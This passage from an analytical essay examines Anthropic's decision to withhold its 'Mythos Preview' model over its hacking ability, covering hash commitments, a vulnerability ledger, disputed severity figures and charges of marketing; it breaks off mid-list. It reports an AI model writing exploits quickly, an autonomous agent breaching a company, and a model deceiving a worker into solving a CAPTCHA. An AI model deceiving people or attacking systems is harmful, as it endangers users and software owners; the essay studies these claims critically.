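The most sobering result came from curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of products. Specialists had examined its code many times, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was much better than the earlier tools. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he recalls that AI-written reports had been mostly worthless for years, but that good ones began to arrive in about March, the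 month before Anthropic's announcement.

Curl is one unusually well-checked program, so a search may find little in it because few flaws are left. Epoch AI's reading is that older tools had already found most of them. The result is much weaker evidence about the neglected software that runs in hospitals or factories, which may never have been checked with any tool.

AISLE, a security start-up, made a bolder challenge with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which small open-weight models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The experiment did not test whether the models could find such flaws in a large body of code, which the thousand runs on OpenBSD suggest is the expensive part of the work. A model that reported flaws everywhere would recognise every real one and still be useless, because somebody would have to check all its false alarms.

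Mythos Preview's clearest advantage may have been that it reduced that checking. It can try to exploit a suspected flaw, which often shows whether the flaw is real and how much it matters. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Cloudflare, another company that tried the model, noticed that it raised few false alarms. For a volunteer with many reports to check, this accuracy could matter more than a longer list of flaws.

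The uneven evidence makes a stronger case for withholding the model than the publicity about thousands of flaws did. If good tools for finding vulnerabilities were already common, the scarce skill was turning vulnerabilities into exploits, and a public Mythos Preview without safeguards would have supplied that skill. The danger is greatest when a software maker has announced and fixed a flaw but users have not yet installed the patch, because attackers don't have to find the flaw themselves. Axios reported that Mythos wrote an exploit for one such Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Defenders without access to Mythos could still find flaws with Opus 4.6 or its rivals, though they had to do more of the checking themselves.

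### What attacks in autumn 2026 can show

In autumn 2026, about half a year after Anthropic's warning, officials reported attacks in which people had used AI. These reports support the general claim that AI helps attackers, but they are much weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because attackers had other tools. By October, open-weight models were only six or seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so an attack using an open-weight model could have happened whether or not Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April.

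The timing of the attacks doesn't settle much either. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. Attacks in September or October came slightly before that and may not have needed such a capable model. AISI's tests had suggested that several models could already compromise badly defended networks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had also shown that an autonomous agent could get into a real company's systems, which simulations could not establish.

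As with voice fraud, victims may be unable to tell which tool the criminals used. If no one traces an attack to Mythos Preview, the reason could be that gated access worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

Technical details of individual attacks would be more useful than totals. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn a published flaw into an exploit, and that Mythos Preview did it much faster and without help. If investigators found amateurs using new exploits within hours after a fix was announced, that would be the danger Anthropic described. Attackers who used AI to write convincing emails or try stolen passwords more quickly would do real harm, but not the kind that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

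## Proof without disclosure: hash commitments and the public record of flaws

The most convincing evidence for Anthropic's April claim was a set of unpatched flaws, and publishing them would have given attackers a way into other people's computers. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and admitted that secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify. Other dangerous abilities raise the same problem, because better evidence can do more harm if it is published. Developers therefore keep it private and ask people to trust them.

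A commitment hash partly solves the problem of proof without disclosure. The developer computes a short code from a secret document and publishes only the code. When it is safe, the developer publishes the document, and anyone can check that it produces the same code. Anthropic published 15 of these codes in April 2026 and has listed several thousand more since.

### How a commitment hash works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length, and always gives the same code for the same document. Suppose a surveyor discovers that burglars could enter a museum through its cellar. She wants to prove later that she knew this today, without revealing the weakness to burglars.

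1. She writes down her secret, CELLAR, and numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26.
2. Starting from zero, she multiplies her running total by 31, adds the number of the next letter and keeps only the last four digits. After six letters she has 4131.
3. She publishes 4131 in a newspaper.
4. Once the museum has secured the cellar, she publishes the word. Readers repeat the calculation and get 4131.

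Changing one letter changes the code, so COLLAR gives 9341 instead. But this toy function has only 10,000 possible codes, so the surveyor could easily find another word that gives 4131 and pretend she had meant that one. A cryptographic hash function makes it practically impossible to find two documents with the same code or to work back from a code to its document. Anthropic's April codes come from the SHA-3 family of functions and have about 2.7 × 10^67 possible values.

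Even a perfect function can't protect a secret that is easy to guess. If the museum has 20 rooms, a burglar can compute the code for each room's name until one matches. A company that committed only to the name of a program and a severity rating would have the same problem. 680 programs and four ratings make 2,720 possibilities, which a laptop could try almost instantly.

The remedy is to add a long string of random characters to the document before computing the code, then publish the string along with the document. If the string contains 128 random bits, someone who has guessed the rest of the document still has about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities to try. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the company's later documents contain, and the list does not mention a random string. But the documents normally include technical details and instructions for reproducing the flaw, which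 an outsider would struggle to guess word for word.

### The 15 codes of 7 April

Seven of the April codes stand for written reports and eight for demonstrations that a flaw is real.

| Subject | Codes |
|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a computer from an ordinary account | 6 |
| Encryption software | 3 |
| Web browsers | 2 |
| Software that runs virtual machines | 1 |
| A smartphone's lock screen | 1 |
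| Crashing an operating system remotely | 1 |
| A logic error in Linux | 1 |

Anthropic promised to replace each code with a link to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner, allowing 90 days for a repair and 45 for users to install it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the codes proved little in the meantime, since the documents "could be empty".

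On 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, all 15 codes were still unopened. This probably didn't break the promise, because Anthropic would have had until 20 August to open the code for a flaw it reported on 7 April. Outsiders couldn't work out the exact deadlines because the company hadn't listed reporting dates beside the codes. But one of the encryption flaws had become public on the day of the announcement, and the usual 45-day wait after a patch would have ended on 22 May, so Anthropic could have opened that code then. It is unclear whether the company has opened any of the codes since July, so they do not yet show that it keeps such promises.

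### The ledger

On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger with a separate code for each flaw. An entry begins with only a code and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after it has reported the flaw to the people who maintain the software, and names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the day after the ledger opened, that Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, even if the public knows nothing about it.

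The ledger cannot replace the April promise. It uses a different SHA-3 function, which produces longer codes, so its code for a flaw will never match the April code for the same flaw. Anthropic has to publish the original file to show what an April code refers to.

The dates in the ledger are also weaker evidence than they appear. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the code or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure only that a document existed by the day its code became public. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the ledger's page on a critical flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, dates the commitment to 26 March, eight weeks before the ledger opened.

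Anthropic revealed the wolfSSL flaw on 2 June. On 1 December it was still withholding the document behind the hash, because the document mentions other unpublished flaws. Readers therefore know what the flaw is but cannot check the commitment. Better proof comes from wolfSSL's own release notes of 8 April, which Solar Designer (2026) posted to a security mailing list. In them, wolfSSL rated the flaw critical and thanked Carlini for reporting it.

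The ledger does guard against one kind of cheating, which is to publish many codes and open only those that turn out to be right. A tipster could do this with codes for 100 different football results. Under Anthropic's rule, a code stays in the ledger even if the company withdraws the finding, so readers can count the codes it has not opened.

Some of those are late. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had missed its deadline for publishing some serious flaws, which it had reported over 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, had warned of this in June, when ten findings were already more than 90 days old and another 168 were about to be. He also noticed that the policy contradicted itself. Anthropic promised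 in one passage to publish details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but said in another that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch.

Delaying disclosure may protect people who use the unrepaired software, but it also postpones the only check outsiders can make. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will cut the disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. It explained that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it was seeing more of these rediscoveries. If so, keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to, and so, probably, does withholding the model that found it.

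### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the ledger gives these totals in its update of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

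Not every flaw passes through each of these stages in turn. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic reported, outside firms reviewed only 1,862 first. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The widely quoted 94.2% rate of valid findings therefore applies to the 6,376 that the firms examined, and is weak evidence about most of the reports that maintainers received.

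The experience of curl, the data-transfer program, suggests how different unchecked reports can be. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers its findings without human review. By early November curl's maintainer had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Projects whose code has been checked less thoroughly may get more useful reports, but curl's maintainer had to sort through these himself.

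Anthropic counts a bug as "valid" if it is real, even if it is a duplicate or not worth fixing. The outside firms that review the findings decide whether a bug is real, but they often cannot know whether somebody has already reported it or whether the maintainers will want to fix it, because Anthropic learns this only after sending the report. For example, a program might crash when its own administrator gives it a badly written settings file. The maintainers may leave that bug alone, because the administrator could have switched the program off anyway. Anthropic says that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

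By that measure, maintainers have patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. The share was 6% when the ledger opened, with 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Anthropic said in May that the figure was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers repaired flaws without announcing it, and many were so overworked that a few had asked the company to slow down. These reasons are all plausible, and maintainers' workload does limit how much a head start can achieve.

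### How serious the flaws are

In April Anthropic estimated that it had found over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, extrapolating from 198 reports its contractors had reviewed. The dashboard now allows a better check because it compares Claude's severity ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings. The firms rated 189 of these critical and 1,222 high. Most candidates still await review, so the April estimate could still prove right, but outside reviewers have confirmed far fewer serious flaws than it projected.

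Claude and the firms gave exactly the same rating 88% of the time. Agreement was much lower for critical, the most severe rating. The firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered most of the rest to high.

The 88% may also be too favorable. In May, Anthropic counted all the reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of them as that serious. The equivalent figure from the November comparison is 96%, but that comparison covers only findings on the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it reports to maintainers, so findings that reviewers had downgraded were probably less likely to be included.

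Maintainers have been more sceptical. In September, Garrity, who works for a security vendor that sells information about which vulnerabilities to repair first (VulnCheck), looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that highly. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes an encryption flaw that Claude and an outside firm rated high but the maintainer rated medium. Nobody had yet triggered it in a running program.

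Anthropic answers that Claude cannot see the project-specific rules that maintainers apply. That explains the disagreement, but it doesn't make Claude's ratings more useful, because the danger of a flaw depends on how people use the software. But Garrity was probably comparing only a small minority of the findings, since maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish a security notice. He also complained that the ledger leaves out the standard measurements behind each rating, which would show where Claude and the maintainers disagree.

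### Totals that did not reconcile

Garrity's September audit also found that Anthropic's totals were inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. One list contained 70 entries from the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, while the main ledger contained 82. The ledger also listed 247 entries as withdrawn or duplicate, more than it listed as fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's rate of valid findings. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

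Timing may explain part of the gap in patches, because a patch can appear in the dashboard's count immediately, while its details appear in the ledger only after the disclosure window closes. Timing less easily explains why two lists of already published flaws had different lengths, which looks like poor bookkeeping. The number of withdrawn entries is a poor measure of false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the document and needs to compute a new code.

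Anthropic has since corrected some of its figures. Its November totals for reported and acknowledged findings were lower than October's because many of its reports had duplicated one another. In early October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but the November figure was 3,225. It has also added the FreeBSD flaw it showcased in April, which was missing from the ledger when Garrity looked in June. These corrections make the record more trustworthy but also show that the earlier totals were too high.

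A week after the November update, VulnCheck published a much harsher follow-up, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compared 217 fixed flaws with 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure". The 217 are only the entries that the ledger marks as fixed, whereas Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patches. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, over twice the ledger's count of fixes. The comparison is also unfair to the maintainers, who had not received most of the 37,966 candidate findings.

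VulnCheck's follow-up also misread the rise in duplicates, from two in September to over 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and repairing the flaws first. Anthropic's glossary reserves this label for flaws that the company has listed twice. When somebody else has already reported a flaw, Anthropic marks its entry as withdrawn. The increase is evidence that Anthropic had counted its own work twice, which is embarrassing but unrelated to what outsiders can find.

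VulnCheck also reported that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and concluded that the claims of danger were unconvincing. The low number is weak evidence either way. Anthropic reported the flaws so that maintainers could repair them before attackers found them. One would expect a low number if this had worked, but also if the flaws had never been much use to attackers.

### What a code leaves unproved

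The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the project's first progress report in June. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", because Anthropic had found so many flaws and maintainers had patched almost none. He called Anthropic's refusal to release details, which amounted to saying "trust us", a big problem.

The slow repairs have a fairly ordinary explanation, but Schneier was right about trust. An unopened code does not even prove that a document exists, since anyone can publish 56 random characters. The codes let outsiders check the company's claims later, but only if the company opens them. Schneier also said flatly that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. A reader named Chris Drake replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the missing data he was complaining about.

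Opening a code proves that the company had a particular document when it published the code. If the document describes a real flaw, the company knew about the flaw by then. This rules out one kind of dishonesty, in which a company announces thousands of secret discoveries and later takes credit for whatever other people find, but most of the argument about Mythos Preview is about other things.

A code does not show who or which model found a flaw, or whether anyone else had found it earlier. Garrity described an OpenSSL vulnerability that the start-up AISLE discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The dashboard's totals combine Mythos Preview with other Claude models, some of which the public could already use, so they can't measure what withholding Mythos Preview kept from the public.

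Other models might have found the same flaws, and even a perfectly kept ledger could not show whether they would have. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* pointed out that all eight open-weight models in AISLE's experiment had detected the FreeBSD flaw, but that experiment did not test whether the models could search for flaws.

The ledger is least informative about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits, which was the best justification for withholding the model. It mostly records vulnerabilities, and a page may describe one that nobody has yet reproduced. The April codes for demonstrations are more relevant, especially the two for attacks on web browsers. Publishing the documents behind those codes would therefore matter more than Anthropic adding another thousand entries to the ledger. Even those documents would show only that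 the model had succeeded at least once, perhaps with help, not how often it could succeed.

The ledger still has some value. In April, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the system card for having no list of flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-alarm rate. The ledger and dashboard now provide a version of each, and Garrity found Anthropic's mistakes using the company's own data. But even a complete record of flaws could not show whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model.

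### Why the method suits software

Software flaws are unusually well suited to delayed disclosure because most become much less dangerous once maintainers have repaired them and users have installed the patch. A company can then publish the details with little risk, so it can promise in advance to do so by a certain date. Once they are published, anyone with the old version of the program can test whether the flaw was real. Maintainers can confirm it sooner, as wolfSSL's did within two weeks of receiving Anthropic's report. Anthropic says it will agree on a longer timetable for exceptions, such as flaws in equipment that is hard to update.

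A company that thought its model could help someone make a biological weapon could not say when it would be safe to publish the document supporting its claim. The human body can't be patched like software, so the document could remain dangerous for decades. The company could publish a hash of the document but might never be able to reveal the document itself. Checking the claim could also require dangerous laboratory work.

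A claim that a model can change people's political opinions is hard to verify even though the evidence, an experiment on volunteers, might be safe to publish immediately. Publishing a hash of the plan before the experiment began could still be useful, because the company could not then change the plan to suit the results. But the hash would not show that the volunteers resembled voters or that the effect lasted, and no software maintainer could confirm the finding by reading a few lines of a program. Outsiders would need to repeat the experiment, whereas checking a biological claim may require examiners who can see the evidence inside the company.

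## The charge of publicity seeking

People who cannot check a danger claim often judge the company making it instead. Critics accused OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 of using a warning as an advertisement. Spelled out, their argument has four steps:

1. A danger claim makes a model look powerful.
2. The developer gains from this.
3. The gain explains why the developer made the claim.
4. People should therefore discount the claim.

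Danger claims plausibly make models look powerful, and developers plausibly profit from this, though there is less evidence for it than critics tend to assume. It is much harder to show that a particular company made its claim for that reason. Even if it did, its motive would be a reason to distrust its word, but not to ignore other people's tests.

### The effect of a warning on its audience

A good experiment would give two groups the same information about a model and tell only one group that the developer thought it too dangerous to release. If that group rated the model as more capable, or would pay more for it, the warning would be working as an advertisement. There is little evidence of this kind, but two related studies are informative.

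*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that flattered its users. Some people saw a banner warning about the flattery, and others saw one that also explained the flattery's effects. Both groups trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, and were slightly less likely to want to use it again. The longer warning also lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers, but only by 0.14 standard deviations. This means that someone who saw the warning would give a lower rating than someone who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

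A warning that a model flatters its users can make it look worse, because flattery is a fault. But security companies will pay for a model that can find flaws in software, so a warning about that ability may impress the same people it alarms. A danger claim probably works as an advertisement only when the danger is also a skill that somebody wants to buy.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University about whether AI could cause human extinction. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. This evidence is limited because the audience had chosen to attend, Soares works for an institute that warns about this risk, and people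 can fear AI without admiring any one company's model. Still, if danger claims work similarly, they will impress general readers much more than the engineers who decide which security tools to buy.

In April 2026, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about Mythos Preview. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the column in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Friedman called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign" and said that superintelligent AI was arriving early. By June, Schneier thought so many outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims that people took the model's superiority for granted. He called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move".

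It is hard to know how much of this reaction came from the warning. In its system card, Anthropic also called the model its most capable yet and reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. Friedman might have been just as impressed if Anthropic had put the model on sale and reported the same scores.

Share prices would not settle the question either. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that news of the model first got out about two weeks before the announcement, when Anthropic accidentally published a draft. Anthropic was not publicly traded, so investors could react only by trading other companies' shares. If they sold shares in security companies, it might have been because they expected more attacks or because they expected the model to replace those companies' products.

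### Criti-hype

Critics can help advertise a company's product. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its product and turns it into a warning. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* takes an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the sales pitch. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, published by Vice, admits that Vice's own technology reporters are often fond of criti-hype.

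Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a good example. The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells audiences that GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. His version is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's system card, which does not mention that people prompted the model and intervened along the way. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

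The word criti-hype is useful for describing how a claim spreads, but it assumes that the claim is inflated. Anyone who uses it still has to show that the product can't do what the company says.

Sceptics also pass on claims without checking them. Newport reported that the chief executive of Hugging Face had tried small models on Anthropic's showcased flaws, and that the security researcher Stanislav Fort had separately got a similar result. A reader pointed out that both reports came from the same limited experiment by AISLE, which had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. Newport had therefore counted the same experiment twice as evidence against Anthropic.

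Some opponents of the AI industry are dissatisfied with this style of criticism. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they consider inadequate for understanding what the industry is doing.

### What a developer gains and loses

Anthropic's revenue did grow after April. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $30 billion that month, and Willison (2026) put it at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The publicity may have helped, but customers were mostly paying for other models. The public could not use a model of the Mythos class until June. In July, Fable 5 made up 8% of spending on Anthropic's models in an index based on the bills of 70,000 companies, while the older Opus 4.8 made up 28%.

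Fable 5's high price probably put many customers off, and fame could have led them to try Anthropic's cheaper models instead. But OpenAI's annualised revenue also rose by 35% in part of a quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6, which Willison considered in the same class as Fable. A company can evidently do well just by selling a strong model.

There is better evidence that the warning attracted valuable customers. Platformer noted reports that US officials had urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos Preview. Officials don't usually recommend a company's new product to banks, and organisations that fear an attack are likely to buy a tool that helps them prevent one.

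Investors were another audience. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggests that safety warnings helped them look like cautious market leaders when they needed capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as deaths in war. Her point applies well to the two companies' general warnings in September, but less well to Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, which concerned hacking, an existing problem.

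Fear of AI can also hurt the industry. According to a criminal complaint, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. A few days earlier, somebody had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. Nobody can blame these attacks on one company's danger claim, but Platformer argues that AI executives helped create the public's hostility by talking about catastrophe for a decade. A frightened public may demand stricter laws, and a worried government can stop sales altogether, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June.

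The company also gives up sales while it withholds a model. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who thought releasing Mythos would probably raise Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay objects that he never explained the estimate, and suggests that Anthropic was building excitement about an unfinished model before its share listing. The estimate does look much too high. If the companies in the July index were typical, Fable 5 was earning about $5 billion a year. But $5 billion a year is still a lot of revenue to postpone, and the model was finished enough for about 50 organisations to use it in April.

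### Whether the gain explains the claim

Altman called Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that April that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also predicted that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time", which would be surprising if fear were such effective marketing. Altman and Dresser both worked for Anthropic's main competitor, and the memo also accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

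OpenAI was restricting its own models in the same months, so the charge that gated access is marketing would also apply to it. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, only to vetted users through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It also restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research.

Altman had been warning about AI for much longer than that. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and by September 2026 he was again warning that the leading models were dangerous. His accusation may still be true, since competitors may understand each other's marketing well, but his word alone is a poor reason to believe it.

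Critics with less at stake also thought the warning was marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, came to a similar view after the model found little in his program, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. These are good reasons to think Anthropic oversold the model's ability to find flaws, but they don't show that it issued the warning to win publicity, because a company can sincerely overrate its own product.

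Evidence about motive would have to come from what people at Anthropic said in private, or from a case where the honest decision differed from the one that would bring more publicity. In the draft that leaked in March, Anthropic already described the model as "a step change" and predicted that similar models would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. But Anthropic had written the draft for publication, so it shows that the company planned to praise the model and warn about it together, but not what staff believed.

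Critics could make more of another possible motive, a shortage of computing capacity. Dresser's memo said that Anthropic had failed to acquire enough of it. According to Willison, Anthropic was still planning in July to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because of concerns about capacity, but competition from GPT-5.6 led it to keep the model in the more expensive ones. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it gave up less by withholding the model than it seemed to, and danger was a more flattering explanation than a lack of chips.

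But a shortage would not explain everything. Anthropic could have rationed the model by price, and it did not need to give first access to organisations that look after important software. It also kept blocking requests about hacking after it began selling Fable 5. Limited capacity may have made the decision easier, but Anthropic was evidently also worried about misuse.

### How much a motive should count

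A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, and the size of the effect can be worked out with an example. Suppose that a listener starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Developers of dangerous models announce the danger nine times in ten. Developers of harmless models who gain nothing from publicity announce a danger one time in ten, by mistake. After hearing an announcement, the listener should be 90% confident that the model is dangerous:

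0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose that publicity tempts developers of harmless models to announce a danger six times in ten. The listener's confidence should rise only to 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

The announcement has lost most of its value as evidence of danger, but it does not suggest that the model is harmless. If an independent laboratory then runs a test that 80% of dangerous models and only 10% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 60% to 92%, or from 90% to 99%. The developer's motive changed the estimate by 30 percentage points before the test and changes it by about six afterwards.

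Newport concludes that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until others can verify them. That is sensible if it means suspending judgement. But he also suggests that Mythos Preview might just be Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few tests, partly because it scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He calls this gain incremental, but it means Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks. Outside tests of exploit-building later found a much larger improvement.

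*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay by Schneier and David Lie, was more careful than Newport or Schneier's later post. Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had shown only a "highlight reel" and had not given the model's false alarm rate. Other researchers had found that models which detect nearly every real bug also report convincing but nonexistent bugs in patched code. If Mythos Preview did the same, attackers and defenders would both still need experts to separate the real bugs from the false ones.

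They also expected the model to do worst on software unlike its training material, such as the software in medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knew one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there, but 50 large companies could not supply enough expertise to defend all of them. They therefore wanted Anthropic to admit academics and specialists.

Even so, Schneier and Lie wrote that "none of this is an indictment of Anthropic" and took its decision to withhold the model as a sign that the company was serious. Their main complaint was that one private company was choosing whose systems to defend first, which would be a problem even if the danger claim were entirely true and Anthropic didn't want publicity.

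Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was more suspicious. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she points out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. She argues that calling the decision a public service suited the company's image, when it "simply obscures experts’ abilities to independently validate their claims". Henry Ajder, another expert quoted there, thought the claims were substantial and the announcement was not "security theatre".

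Khlaaf was right that most researchers could not check the claims, although AISI did test the model that month. Anthropic has since supplied part of what she asked for by publishing the share of reviewed findings that proved real. Ottenheimer, the security blogger behind flyingpenguin, noted that this share does not apply to the many findings nobody had checked. Comparisons with existing tools would be more useful, because they help show how much danger the model adds. Anthropic's account of the FFmpeg flaw that automated tests had missed is such a comparison, but it is a single example that the company picked.

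Others thought the caution was justified, based on more than Anthropic's word. Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that danger claims create buzz, but he checked one of the flaws himself. He found OpenBSD's repair, dated 25 March, and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. He also cited Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-written bug reports used to be obvious rubbish, but real ones had begun to arrive about a month earlier.

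Stenberg was also spending hours a day on such reports before the announcement. The reports came from AI tools in general, so his later disappointment with Mythos Preview does not contradict this. They support Anthropic's warning about hacking but not its claim that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models.

Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked Alex Stamos for an outside opinion on Project Glasswing. Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and now works for a security company, called it "really necessary". He expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

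### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A warning is most useful when it names a particular danger, gives outsiders something to check and reaches people who can act on it. An advertisement can manage without any of these, as long as it leaves buyers impressed. The main danger claims differ a good deal in these respects:

| Claim | Danger named | What outsiders could check at the time | Who could act on it |
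|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, abuse, spam | Samples and a smaller version | Researchers building detectors |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Unspecified misuse | A research paper | Nobody in particular |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | Imitation of people's voices | Selected recordings | Banks and policymakers |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | A few repaired flaws | Software companies and maintainers |

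By this standard, Meta's statement about Voicebox was close to useless as a warning, whatever Meta intended. Anthropic's was much better, but it could still be an advertisement. An advertisement can also be a true and specific warning, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about fires.

The intended audience is an especially poor guide to whether Anthropic's warning was genuine, because the organisations that had to repair their software would also be paying customers once their free credits ran out. Free reports to volunteer maintainers are better evidence of a genuine warning, as are private briefings, which bring no publicity. Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities.

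Precise figures can also give a misleading impression of openness. Liu (2026) writes in *模型太强而不敢发布* that in November 2026, after Mills reported employees' fears about unreleased models, some people again dismissed the warnings as boasting. Liu suggests that laboratories would regain more trust by revealing how they assess risks and what can restrain them than by issuing more warnings.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text (lower is better). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and breakthroughs in hacking and mathematics began to appear below 0.8. These figures are far more specific than a claim that a model is too dangerous to release, but outsiders cannot measure them for a model they do not have.

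## The charge of keeping competitors out

Publicity fades, but a law or an exclusive contract can hold rivals back for years. Critics therefore also accuse developers of using danger claims to build a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. A danger claim could help build one in four ways:

1. The developer lets only chosen partners use the model, and they get ahead of everyone else.
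2. Governments respond to the warning with rules that cost rivals more than they cost the developer.
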